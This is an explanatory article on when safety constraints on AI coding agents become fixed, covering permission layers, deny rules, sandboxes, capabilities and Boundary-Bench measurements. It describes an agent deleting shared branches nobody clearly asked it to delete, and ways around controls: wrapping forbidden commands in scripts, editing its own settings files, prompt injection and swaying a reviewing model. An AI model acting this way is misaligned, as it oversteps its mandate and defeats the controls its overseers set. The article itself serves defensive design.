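# Binding time of safety constraints in agent toolchains

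## What binding time means for a constraint on an agent

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop. A tool is ordinary software outside the model, such as a function that reads a file, runs a shell command or sends an email. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that gives the tool's name and arguments. The model can't run the tool itself, so a surrounding program called the harness picks up the request and runs it. The same shell tool that lists a folder can also wipe a disk, so people who deploy agents set constraints, which restrict which tool calls may run or what the calls may affect.

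The binding time of a constraint is the stage at which it becomes fixed, so that nobody who acts later in the chain can lift it. In this chain, developers write the harness, an administrator configures it, a user starts a session and answers its questions, the model proposes calls, and in some products a second model reviews them. Once the administrator has fixed a constraint, the user cannot waive it. If the user decides call by call instead, the constraint depends heavily on how carefully the user reads each question, even after answering dozens of others.

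### One call from proposal to execution

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes the main loop of an open-source harness. The harness assembles the model's input from the user's request, the conversation so far and descriptions of the available tools. The model returns either a final answer, which ends the turn, or one or more proposed calls. The harness puts each proposal into a standard form, with an identifier, a tool name and decoded arguments, and answers a malformed one with an error message that the model reads on the next pass. It then runs the permission check and logs the result. If the check denies a call, the model receives a message saying so. If the call needs confirmation, the harness asks the user or the application it runs inside, and cancels the call if the answer is no. The harness executes the remaining calls, logs how each one started and ended, cleans the output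 and adds it to the model's input. The loop repeats up to a fixed number of rounds.

The permission check is a function of four inputs with three possible results:

D: tool × arguments × runtime state × policy → {allow, ask, deny}

Runtime state includes whether the session is read-only. The policy is the set of rules in force. The model supplies two of the four inputs, the tool and its arguments, so the function also needs the other two.

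Agentao checks a tool call against several layers of policy in order and stops at the first match. It first refuses anything on a fixed list of unsafe operations, then anything that would change data in a read-only session, then anything covered by a denial rule for that particular run. It then consults the general rules of the user or host application, then the presets of the chosen mode, and finally the tool's own default. A host rule that allows a call therefore overrides a denial in the mode presets, but not a denial written for the run. This means two denials with identical wording can differ in force, depending on who can write a rule that is checked before them.

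### The old branches

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents did more than anyone had asked. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one case in which a user told the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a named line of work in a code repository, and programmers usually have some branches on their own machines and others on a shared team server. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local branches.

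Suppose the team had a constraint that the agent must not delete anything on the shared server. Let F be the set of tool calls that would break it. F is larger than it looks because the agent can delete a branch through the version-control program, the hosting service's API, or a script it wrote earlier, and a rule that matches one of these forms leaves the others open. The constraint is about what a call does, but the harness receives text. *Tether* (2026), which describes a monitor for agents that work in a terminal, treats this as the main difficulty with shell commands, because the text often doesn't show what a command will do, and running it to find out may do the damage.

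### Early binding, late binding and four stages

Programmers use "binding time" for the moment when a program fixes an association, such as the one between a function's name and the code that runs under that name. Early binding happens before the program runs and stays fixed while it runs. Late binding happens during the run, when the program looks up what the name currently refers to. Research on configurable software uses the term more broadly. *Small Yet Configurable* (Tërnava, Lesoil et al., 2026) defines it as the point at which developers or users resolve some variability in a system, anywhere from the requirements phase to run time. The paper's example is grep, a small program that searches text. Whoever builds grep can leave out support for large files, which removes it for everyone who uses that build. Each user can still choose, at each run, whether a search ignores the difference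 between upper and lower case.

*Dimensions of Software Configuration* (Siegmund, Ruckel and Siegmund, 2020) distinguishes four binding times: build, deployment, load and run time. *An Extended Model of Software Configuration* (Mahdavi-Hezaveh, Fatima and Williams, 2022) keeps all four and gives a typical artifact for each. The branch constraint could be bound at any of them.

| Stage | Typical artifact in ordinary software | The branch constraint at this stage |
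|---|---|---|
| Build | Build script | Developers leave out every tool that could reach the server |
| Deployment | Configuration file | An administrator gives the agent a login without the right to delete |
| Load | Properties file | The harness reads a rule against server deletions when the session starts |
| Run | Database or user interface | A person or a second model refuses the call when it comes up |

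Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues define binding time as the time at which a configuration setting receives its value. This definition is not quite enough for a safety constraint, because a setting can receive one value at load time and another ten minutes later. The second assignment is harmless if it changes the color of a menu, but it can also lift a safety constraint. A constraint therefore counts as bound from the earliest stage after which no later actor can lift it.

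### Nested sets of calls

A little notation makes this exact. Let R₁ be the set of calls that could still run once the build is finished, counting everything that later actors have the power to permit. Let R₂, R₃ and R₄ be the same set after deployment, after loading and after the run-time decision. Later stages can only remove calls from what earlier stages left possible:

R₁ ⊇ R₂ ⊇ R₃ ⊇ R₄

The branch constraint is bound at the first stage whose set contains no member of F. If the agent's login cannot delete anything on the server and the agent has no other way in, R₂ contains no member of F, and the constraint is bound at deployment. If the login can delete and only a person's refusal can prevent a deletion, the calls in F remain reachable until the person answers.

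Some designs enforce the nesting themselves. *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for agents that deal with one another, has four stages. The developer declares a set of capabilities, the operator selects a subset, an authority checks that it is a subset and signs it, and at run time a session between two agents receives at most the capabilities that both agents' signed sets share. Adding a capability along the way would require forging a signature. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) proves a related property for a policy engine, under stated assumptions about how rules combine. Once the owner's policy has made an action eligible, each further restriction works like a set intersection, so it can't enlarge what is allowed, and the order of the rules doesn't matter. Neither result protects against an owner who starts with too large a set. If the developer declares server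 deletions and the operator selects them, the branches can still be deleted with every signature in the chain valid.

Approvals let an agent make more calls without breaking the nesting, because the sets R₁ to R₄ contain every call that somebody could still permit, not only those the agent may make without asking. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) calls the authority an agent holds at rest its baseline. The agent's envelope contains the baseline and extends to a limit, set by the owner, beyond which nobody can grant authority without changing the policy. R₁ to R₄ are envelopes. An approval lets a call run that is outside the baseline but inside the envelope, so a constraint against that call was not yet bound. In the permission check, "ask" means that binding has been deferred for that call. "Deny" marks a bound constraint only if nobody at a later stage can change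 the denial.

*MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for groups of agents that delegate work to one another, makes the same distinction within a single policy that assigns one rule to each tool. No one can enable a tool with a "never" rule during the current request, but the user can allow a tool that requires confirmation through an explicit decision tied to the same rule and scope. In one variant, agents pass the policy down the delegation chain and may narrow it but not widen it.

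In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, one setting can change the binding time of a sandbox limit without changing the sandbox itself. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex on a local machine combines a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces around files and network, with an approval policy that controls when the agent must stop and ask. As Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, an agent that reaches the boundary can request to run an action outside it. The sandbox limit is therefore a default that an approval can lift. But when the approval policy is set to "never", there is nothing to review, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, and the same limit is final for as long as that setting stands.

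It is risky to infer a constraint's binding time from a product's list of features. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) classifies Codex's sandbox modes, once chosen, as immutable boundaries. This is a fair description of the mode, which stays fixed during the session, but a fixed mode does not guarantee that every action stays inside the sandbox.

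A bound constraint is fixed only for those who can't change it. An administrator who sets a constraint on Monday can change the configuration on Tuesday, which amounts to returning to an earlier stage and starting again. When one programmer installs the agent, configures it and answers its questions, a deployment setting binds the model but hardly anyone else, because the programmer can edit it.

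### Writing a rule, deciding a case, enforcing the decision

Discussions of agent permissions often conflate three moments. First, someone writes a rule. Later, when the agent makes a tool call, someone or something decides whether to allow it. A mechanism then enforces that decision by running the tool or blocking the call.

A constraint on an agent binds when it is written if the rule leaves no discretion and nobody can change it later. If the rule leaves the case to somebody's judgment, the constraint binds when that person decides. For example, a settings file written in January might deny every deletion on a shared server, and neither the user nor the agent can edit the file. The harness still checks each call against that rule in June, but the outcome for every matching call has been fixed since January. If a line in the file instead makes the harness ask before any change to the server,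 the outcome remains open until the user answers.

A sentence in the model's instructions, such as "never delete remote branches", differs from both. Someone wrote it early, but the acting model decides whether to follow it, and no mechanism enforces it. F stays in the envelope until the end, so the constraint never binds. Wang and colleagues found that 5 of 14 policy layers in production systems, including the instruction files that Claude Code and Cursor read, depend on the model's own compliance, which they consider no better than asking the agent for a promise. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) concludes that a defense has to be a mechanism that the harness enforces. An instruction is still useful because it may make a bad proposal less likely, but it is a different kind of safeguard.

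Deciding and enforcing can also happen at different times. In Agentao's published loop, the harness decides on all the calls in a batch before it executes any of them, so the second call may run in a state that the first has changed since the check. The gap is wider when a check reads the text of a command but the consequences depend on what the command does when it runs. *Tether* narrows this gap by running the command in a layer that holds back its file changes, intercepting its network requests, and inferring from its system calls what it does, such as reading, copying or uploading something.

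Who has access to each of the three moments also matters. *Agenra* (2026), a policy language with a verified checker, assigns them to different parties. The application installs the rules and controls who may issue approvals, and the monitor checks each call. The agent may propose calls but not change the policy or issue an approval. If it could do either, it could give itself permission to delete the branches.

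### Three yardsticks

The usual argument for binding late is flexibility. A constraint settled before the agent starts has to anticipate the work, and Wang and colleagues argue that users cannot fully do this because new sub-goals emerge during execution and the agent replans. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, reports the same tradeoff. Methods that check a system before deployment can give sound guarantees, but only for finite workflows specified in advance. Monitors that work during the run are easier to deploy but guarantee only the next step or a short stretch. In the example of the old branches, if the user did mean the ones on the server, a login without the right to delete would block the job the user wanted done.

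Auditability is the extent to which someone can establish afterwards, from the records, what happened. Jin and colleagues require that the trace of every executed call contain a permission decision, a start and an end, in that order. They point out that without such a record, the host may be unable to determine which call or decision caused a failure. For a missing branch, one would want to know which call removed it, what rule applied at that moment and who, if anyone, approved it. A log of verdicts alone contains only part of that information, so *MasDrift* also records events that concern the policy.

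Resistance to circumvention has had a standard test for half a century. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, worked out what it would take to let people with different security clearances share one computer when some of them might be hostile. The central idea is the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that user's programs may do. The mechanism has to meet three conditions:

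- It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the check, its verdicts are worth nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs can run without it, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the conditions themselves.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

Anderson applied the conditions to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But programs relied on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system is counted as part of the mechanism, the mechanism fails the size condition, because the operating system had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

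The conditions carry over to agents with little change. For the branches, the questions are whether every route to the server, including scripts and web requests, passes the check, whether the agent can edit the file that holds the rule, and whether anyone could examine the check completely. *Ring-0 by Default* notes that the size condition is demanding but attainable, since the operating-system kernel seL4 has met it. That condition is hard to meet when the check is itself a language model. The paper also describes a tampering problem with a model that reviews calls. The model sits outside the agent, but its input contains the text of the action it judges, so whoever influences that text has some influence on the verdict.

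All three conditions test the mechanism, not the content of the rules. *Agenra* points out that a monitor cannot enforce a rule that is missing from the policy. If the policy has no rule about the shared server, even a flawless check would allow the deletion and log it correctly.

### What products did in April 2026

Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026, along with 59 academic papers and 26 security plugins. Of the production systems, 16 had settings that limit an agent's scope, such as permitted folders or network hosts, 15 had approval by a person during the run, and 14 had written policies. Systems had slightly more than two of these on average, and the survey describes mature products as combining several kinds of check. In 11 of the 14 systems with written policies, the policy was fixed before deployment, and no production system generated or rewrote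 its policy while the agent worked.

The figures rest on public documentation, and a second researcher independently coded only a fifth of the material. They also count the mechanisms a product has rather than the constraints that are bound. In most of the systems with scope settings, users could widen the scope during a session but not narrow it again. The survey found only two that allowed any narrowing, Cursor's administrator policy and OpenClaw. Many of the 16 scope limits were therefore initial settings that later approvals could widen.

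The same survey found no production system with what it calls intent anchoring, in which software, often a second model, checks the agent's actions against the user's request. The category was narrow, since the survey classed a guardrail in the framework CrewAI that uses a model as judge under written policies instead. The finding was soon out of date. In late April, OpenAI released a feature in which a model reviews Codex's requests to leave the sandbox, and from August 14, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans ran with a model-based check of tool calls by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

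## Constraints fixed in the deployment configuration

Claude Code and Codex check a tool call against settings written in advance before a person or a reviewing model considers it. Some of these settings check the text of the call. Others limit the process that runs it or the login it uses, so they hold however the model words the command. This difference explains most of the strengths and weaknesses of configured constraints.

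### Layers of settings

Claude Code reads its settings from five places. Anthropic ranks them, highest first:

1. managed settings, which an organization deploys to its machines
2. settings that the user gives on the command line for one session
3. the user's private settings for one project
4. the settings that a team shares through the project's repository
5. the user's settings for all projects

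For a key that takes a single value, such as whether the sandbox is on, Claude Code uses the value from the highest-ranked source that sets it. A developer's general preferences rank below the team's file, but the developer can override the team's file in the private project file. For a few security settings, Claude Code keeps a stricter value from a lower-ranked source over a looser managed value.

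Claude Code instead combines the lists of allow, ask and deny rules from all five places, and a deny rule from any of them overrides an allow rule from any other, as Anthropic explains. Every file can therefore also add calls that run without asking the user. An organization that objects to this can make the managed settings the only settings source of permission rules.

The binding time of a deny rule depends on who can edit the file that holds it, and the file's precedence matters little. Claude Code applies most settings edits to the running session, so a developer can remove a deny rule from a personal settings file without restarting. A developer without administrator rights on the machine can't remove one from the managed settings.

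A mod is a plugin that runs its own code inside Claude Code. On a machine with neither managed settings nor a company login, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule blocks. Where managed settings exist, the denial stands unless the organization decides otherwise.

The shared project file may come from a stranger whose repository the user has just downloaded, so Claude Code ignores the file's allow rules until the user accepts a dialog that lists them. It applies the deny and ask rules immediately because they only add restrictions. The file also can't start a session in the mode that skips permission prompts.

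Codex keeps the user's defaults in config.toml. A project can have its own version, which overrides the user's only if the user has marked the project as trusted, as Vaughan notes in *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (2026). Administrators use another file, requirements.toml, to limit the values a user may choose. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* includes a line from the company's own requirements that permits only the read-only sandbox mode and the mode that allows writing in the workspace. Users therefore can't choose the mode without a sandbox, but single actions outside the sandbox are still possible because the same configuration sends requests for them to a reviewing model.

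### Matching a call against the rules

When the model proposes a shell command, Claude Code proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It runs any hooks, which are scripts that the user or the organization supplies to inspect calls. A hook can block the call. It can also approve it, but the approval doesn't override a deny or ask rule.
2. It splits a compound command into its parts and strips known wrappers, such as a prefix that sets a time limit.
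3. It compares the parts with the deny rules, then the ask rules, then the allow rules. The first match decides.
4. If nothing matches, the permission mode of the session decides.

A rule consists of a tool name and an optional pattern. `Bash(git log *)` covers shell commands that begin with "git log", and the star stands for any text. A rule does not take precedence by being narrower, so if an administrator denies every command of a cloud provider's command-line tool, an allow rule for one harmless subcommand has no effect. If a deny rule names a tool without a pattern, Claude Code also removes that tool from the model's input, so the model cannot propose calls to it.

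Anthropic designed several details of the rule matching to favor refusal. A compound command is blocked if any part of it is forbidden, and it runs without a confirmation prompt only if every part is allowed. When a file path goes through a symbolic link (a file that points to another file), an allow rule applies only if it matches both the link and its target, while a deny rule applies if it matches either one.

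Codex compares the opening words of a command with a list of rules. According to OpenAI, each rule's outcome is "allow", "prompt" or "forbidden", and the most restrictive outcome applies when several rules match. The words must match in order, so a rule misses a command if an option comes before the expected subcommand, as Vaughan shows in *Codex CLI Rules Engine* (2026). An "allow" rule also runs the command outside the sandbox, so a user who adds one to avoid a prompt also removes the operating-system limits for every command with that opening.

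### When no rule matches

No list of rules covers everything an agent may try. In Claude Code, what happens to a call that matches no rule depends on the permission mode. The table follows Anthropic's *Permission modes* and leaves out a few special cases, such as deleting a home directory.

| Mode | What happens to a call that no rule covers |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading in the project runs; the user decides on most edits, commands and network access |
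| Accept edits | File edits and common file commands in the project also run; the user decides on the rest |
| Plan | Edits wait until the user approves a plan; a reviewing model or the user decides on exploratory commands |
| Auto | Reads and most edits in the project run; a reviewing model decides on most other calls |
| Don't ask | Claude Code refuses every call that would have needed a question |
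| Bypass permissions | The call runs |

In the first four rows, the configuration leaves many calls undecided, so binding waits until somebody answers. In the last two, it decides nearly all calls in advance. A permission missing from the rules then stops the agent under "don't ask", while a missing denial lets the call through under "bypass permissions".

The behavior in the table changes in two circumstances. When the sandbox is on, Claude Code by default runs most sandboxed commands without asking for approval, on the reasoning that the sandbox contains them. In an unattended run, nobody is there to ask, so Manual mode refuses any call that would normally prompt the user unless a rule, a hook or the surrounding program approves it.

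When a command matches no rule, Codex falls back on two layers, the sandbox and the approval policy. The sandbox is on by default, according to *Inside the Codex Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026). In Claude Code, the user or the organization has to turn the sandbox on.

### A configuration for the old branches

Suppose an administrator wants to keep Claude Code from deleting branches on the team's server. The following managed settings prevent most such deletions. The format doesn't allow comments, so the notes come after the settings.

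```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Bash(git push *)", "mcp__*"],
    "blockWritesOutsideWorkingDirectories": true
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "network": {
      "allowManagedDomainsOnly": true,
      "allowedDomains": ["registry.npmjs.org"]
    }
  }
}
```

| Entry | Effect on the branches |
|---|---|
| `Bash(git push *)` | Refuses the usual form of a remote deletion, together with every other push |
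| `mcp__*` | Removes all tools from external tool servers, which run outside the sandbox and may hold their own login to the hosting service |
| `blockWritesOutsideWorkingDirectories` | Stops the model's file tools from editing settings files, in every mode |
| `enabled`, `failIfUnavailable` | Put the model's shell commands in the sandbox, and keep Claude Code from starting if the sandbox can't |
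| `allowUnsandboxedCommands` | Prevents the model from retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox |
| `network` | Lets sandboxed commands reach a package registry and nothing else, so the team's server is out of reach |

The last entry provides most of the enforcement. The deny rule mainly returns an early, clear refusal to the model. Without the sandbox entries, the constraint would hold only if the model wrote its command in the expected form.

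The constraint limits the agent considerably, since it can no longer push its own work or fetch a colleague's work through the shell. It binds the model and whoever wrote the repository, but the developer can still loosen it later. Claude Code has a setting that lists commands to run outside the sandbox, and Anthropic provides no way to restrict control of this list to administrators. A developer can add an entry in a personal file, or delete the branch in another terminal window.

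### Limits below the text of a command

If the agent writes a script called tidy.sh that deletes the old branches and then proposes to run it, a rule about pushes won't match the command "./tidy.sh". Anthropic acknowledges that a deny rule for a shell command covers the form the model usually writes and isn't a security boundary around the program. Similarly, a deny rule for a secrets file blocks the built-in reading tool and the shell commands that Claude Code recognizes, but it doesn't block a Python script that opens the file directly.

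The operating system uses different information. Each time a running script tries to open a file or a connection, the kernel, the core of the operating system, allows or blocks the attempt based on the process and the resource. On Linux, Claude Code starts a sandboxed command in a separate network namespace, a private view of the network with no link to the outside. The command can reach outside hosts only through a proxy, a relay program that runs on the same machine outside the sandbox and checks the requested host's name against a list. If tidy.sh starts the version-control program, that program is a child process and inherits the same private view. When it tries to reach the team's server, the proxy blocks the request because the server isn't on the list, and the deletion fails.

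A limit on the connection to the server works even if no one foresaw tidy.sh, because every way of deleting a branch on the server needs that connection. The limit removes from F, the set of calls that would break the constraint, every call that runs in the sandbox and depends on the network, while a pattern removes only the calls that match it.

Codex relies on similar mechanisms. Vaughan lists Apple's Seatbelt on macOS, the kernel features Landlock and seccomp on Linux, and restricted access tokens on Windows. According to OpenAI, network access is off in Codex's default mode for local work, and when a user turns it on, the destination rules also apply to programs that a command starts.

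The sandbox's proxy filters traffic by host name and normally can't read the encrypted contents, so it can't distinguish fetching a branch from deleting one. Anthropic also warns that allowing a broad domain, such as that of a large code-hosting service, may let data leave, and that a program can sometimes disguise which host it is contacting. Operators can reduce these risks by keeping the list of allowed hosts narrow or, if they need stronger guarantees, by using a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

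Only the server can detect that a request is a deletion. If the administrator gives the agent a login without the right to delete, or protects the branches on the server, the server rejects deletions whether they come from a typed command, a script or a tool server. The agent can still fetch and push. This is the most precise and least burdensome constraint for the old branches, and it needs no entry in the agent's settings.

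Restricting an agent's login works only if the agent can't find another login with broader access. By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can read nearly every file on the computer, including those that hold credentials. The administrator can block access to those files and remove login tokens from the command's environment. In a passage that Willison quotes in *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic argues that a credential that never enters a sandbox can't leak from it, whether through an attacker, a user or an inventive model.

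Claude Code can also mask a credential, so that the command receives a placeholder and the proxy inserts the real value when a request goes to an approved host. Masking protects the credential from theft, but it doesn't reduce what the command can do with it. For example, if a masked token has delete permission, the command can still use it to delete a branch on an approved host.

### Keeping settings files away from the agent

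Configured constraints are stored in files, and a coding agent's main task is editing files. Claude Code reloads its settings while it runs, so an agent that added a permission to its own settings could use it moments later. Anderson's requirement that a check be tamper-proof therefore applies to both the settings and the program that reads them.

Claude Code protects these files in two ways. The first is the sandbox, which blocks shell commands from writing to the project's settings files, most of the user's configuration folder, and the places from which Claude Code loads hooks and tool servers, even where the surrounding folder is writable. Hooks and tool servers run outside the sandbox, so a command that could add one could escape it. No allow rule lifts this protection, but turning off the sandbox's file restrictions entirely does.

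The model's own editing tools run outside the sandbox, so the permission mode determines how their edits are controlled. In Manual mode, the user approves or rejects each change to a settings file before the model makes it. In auto mode, the reviewing model usually makes that decision. In both modes, protecting a constraint fixed at deployment therefore depends on a decision made at run time. Bypass mode normally skips that decision. The setting in the example blocks these edits in every mode.

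An exception to the sandbox can give the agent more access than it appears to. If a user lets a script in the project folder run outside the sandbox, the agent can rewrite the script and then run it with the user's full access. Anthropic recommends granting access to a single extra folder or host instead where that is enough, because the command then stays in the sandbox. Where an exception is unavoidable, the user can add a rule requiring approval before each run.

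### What Boundary-Bench measured

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how much limits of this kind hinder an agent in ordinary work. Their software, Boundary-Bench, was published in August 2026 and adds restrictions to Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. They tested 12 model-harness pairs, for example Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex. Each pair attempted every task three times at each of three policy levels, for a total of 9,612 scored runs.

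The levels are nested, so each one keeps the restrictions of the level before:

- **Control.** The agent runs as root, the account that may do anything on a Linux machine, with an open network and a writable file system.
- **Non-root.** The agent runs under an ordinary account. The network and the file system stay open.
- **NIST-derived high.** The agent can reach only 205 listed domains and write only in a small set of folders, and it has no way of regaining privileges. The name refers to a catalog of security controls from the US standards institute NIST.

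Linux enforced the restrictions, and nobody told the agents about them. An agent noticed a restriction only when something failed, for example when a server refused a connection. Before each run, the researchers' software tested every restriction, including by trying to get around it through child processes, and started the run only if all the restrictions held.

At the strictest level, all 12 pairs solved fewer tasks at a higher cost. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate, 7.1 percentage points, but its cost per task rose the most, by 167.3%. The largest drop was 18.3 points, for Claude Sonnet 5, followed closely by GPT-5.6 Luna at 18.0 points, although Luna's cost per task rose by only 16.0%, the least of any model. Davidovich and colleagues ran three trials per task, so they present these figures as a spread and do not rank the models.

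Part of the loss was unavoidable. The researchers checked whether each task still had a solution at the strictest level. For 50 tasks the benchmark's own solution worked unchanged, and for another 32 they wrote a new solution that complied with the policy. The remaining 7 tasks required something that the policy forbids. On the 82 solvable tasks, the losses ran from 2.4 points for Grok 4.5 to 13.5 for Claude Sonnet 5, and the runs of all pairs together ended as follows:

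| Outcome on the 82 solvable tasks | Control | Non-root | NIST-derived high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Removing the agents' root access accounted for about three quarters of the total drop in success, before any limits on the network or files were added. Running without root is the mildest restriction in the experiment, and most organizations would take it for granted. The strictest level adds several limits at once, so their individual effects can't be separated.

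When a route was blocked, the agents hardly ever gave up, and looking for another one raised the cost. The researchers ran two tasks 100 times per condition with GPT-5.6 Luna and read all 200 restricted runs. On one task, compiling a program, success stayed at 84% while the median cost rose 2.9-fold. On the other, success fell from 90% to 29% and the cost tripled. In 97% of cases the extra cost came from workarounds, in which the agent built a tool from source code or found substitute data.

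These workarounds were legitimate because they stayed within limits that the operating system enforced. The same persistence would be much riskier against a rule that matches text. An agent that tries another form of each refused command will eventually propose one that the rule's author didn't anticipate, even without bad intent. Boundary-Bench didn't test text-matching rules, but its runs are a good reason not to rely on such rules alone.

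Whether the policy broke the benchmark's own solution also predicted how much it would hurt performance. On the 32 tasks where it did, success fell from 70.3% to 54.5% and costs rose by a factor of 2.59 on average. On the 50 tasks where the solution still worked, success went from 73.8% to 71.8%, a difference that could be due to chance, and costs rose by a factor of 1.14. An organization could similarly run the known procedure for each of its routine jobs under the planned policy, note what fails, and decide on exceptions before any agent starts.

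The losses from early binding therefore depend heavily on how well the policy fits the work, and this policy was by design not closely tailored to the tasks. The list of allowed domains came, with small changes, from the default list for Claude Code on the web. It already contained 9 of the 30 outside domains that the benchmark's own solutions use, and the researchers deliberately left out the other 21. An administrator who knew the tasks would presumably have allowed some of these. Agents that knew the limits might also have wasted fewer attempts. The published losses are also slightly too high because two of the benchmark's automatic graders rejected valid solutions that the agents had put in an unexpected folder.

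Boundary-Bench doesn't measure security. It included no attacks and didn't count the harmful actions that the limits prevented, so its figures can't show whether the limits would justify losing 7 or 18 points of success. The agents also couldn't ask a person for an exception, so it's unclear how much of that loss a later decision would recover. All the evidence comes from this one benchmark, with every model set to high effort.

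### Lists that go stale

A configuration goes out of date as servers move, tools change their names and projects acquire new dependencies. If it lists permitted hosts, the outdated list blocks something useful and someone complains. An outdated list of forbidden hosts is harder to notice, because it lets through something it should block and there may be no sign of it.

For example, Claude Code has no built-in list of files that hold credentials, so it hides only the files that somebody has listed. If a developer later saves a token in a new place, it stays readable. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* gives a configuration that reverses this default by blocking reads in the entire home directory and then permitting them in the current project. A new secrets file elsewhere in the home directory is therefore unreadable from the start.

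A deny or ask rule can also fail because its tool name is wrong or outdated. Claude Code warns at startup if it doesn't recognize the name, which catches typos and some outdated names. But the check skips names that contain an underscore, which includes the names of all tools from external servers. If the operator of such a server renames its deletion tool, a rule for the old name stops working without a warning, though a rule for the whole server still applies.

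A faulty settings file can also weaken a constraint. If a user or project settings file contains a malformed rule, Claude Code skips that rule and keeps the rest, and an unattended run shows no dialog about the error. Anthropic recommends a diagnostic command that lists the rejected entries. Managed settings are more robust because some of their keys fall back to a stricter value until the administrator repairs them.

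Some constraints also depend on the harness version, and Anthropic's documentation describes gaps that later versions closed. Until version 2.1.285, for example, a project's settings could re-enable the retry outside the sandbox after the user had turned it off. An organization that depends on a particular lock has to make sure its machines run a version that enforces it, and Claude Code has a managed setting for the minimum version.

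Testing catches much of this. Vaughan shows that a Codex rule can include examples of commands it should and shouldn't match, which keeps the rule writer's intention next to the pattern. Boundary-Bench's routine goes further by attempting each forbidden operation before the agent starts and confirming that permitted ones still work. For the old branches, the administrator could create a disposable branch on the server and try to delete it with the agent's login, both when the configuration is new and after every update.

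## Constraints carried by the access an agent holds

A login without the right to delete is an example of constraining an agent through the access it holds. Operating-system researchers have worked on a general form of this idea since the 1960s. Their central concept is the capability, an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it. In a system built on capabilities, a program can't open a file without a capability for it, even if it knows the file's name.

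### The compiler and the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) uses an incident from about 1977 to argue for capabilities. It happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX, and the staff gave the compiler permission to write files there so that it could record which language features people used. It kept those records in a file named STAT. SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file named BILL.

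Users could choose where the compiler wrote its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file, BILL. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, where BILL was stored. Tymshare lost the billing information as a result.

According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own permission for SYSX and the access of whoever started it, and couldn't specify which one to use for a given file. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy. Adding checks to the compiler doesn't work well. Refusing every output file in SYSX would block people who may legitimately write there, and refusing BILL by name would mean updating the compiler for every sensitive file added later.

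Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities. A request to open BILL on the user's authority would then fail, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the system used separate mechanisms to control access to things other than files. By then Hardy needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s to write the rule for when a program could open a file.

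With capabilities, the compiler holds one for STAT and uses it to write its statistics. The user supplies another for the debugging output, and the compiler uses that one to write the output. A user without access to BILL has no capability for BILL to give the compiler, so the compiler needs no list of forbidden names.

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) points out that an agent that reads untrusted text is in a similar position. The harness has the user's access, while the model names the files and commands the harness acts on. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a file, web page or tool result to redirect the agent. The harness then uses the user's access to act on a file or command that the attacker named.

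### Lists on resources, references in programs

Most operating systems attach an access-control list to each resource, which records who may use it and how. A capability system instead keeps a list of capabilities for each program. The two seem interchangeable in theory because both describe the same table of permissions, with a row for each program and a column for each resource. An access-control list stores a column, and a capability list stores a row.

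Miller, Yee and Shapiro reject this equivalence in *Capability Myths Demolished* because the table shows only a single moment and leaves out how programs refer to resources and how their rights change. Under access-control lists, a program names a file in a shared namespace, and the system then checks whether the program's account has the right to access it. Because the name and the right reach the system separately, Tymshare's compiler could combine a user's file name with its own permission.

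Access-control lists also tend to be coarse. Each entry has to identify a party, which in practice is a user account, so every program running under that account gets the same rights. Capability systems can give each running copy of a program its own rights, which matters when two or more agents share a login.

Miller and colleagues define ambient authority as authority that a program uses without selecting it. They compare it to a door that opens automatically for recognized people, without a key. Ordinary file access on Unix works this way because a program presents no credential when it tries to open a file.

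Unix also has a second style. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, show both with two commands that copy a file:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

When a user copies a file with `cp`, the shell passes `cp` two file names, and `cp` opens the files itself. Since the user might name any file, `cp` needs all of the user's access to the file system. When a user copies a file with `cat` through redirection, the shell opens both files and passes `cat` two file descriptors, which are numbers that refer to open files. `cat` needs only these descriptors to make the copy. On today's systems it still runs with the user's full access, but the copy would still work if a system removed that access.

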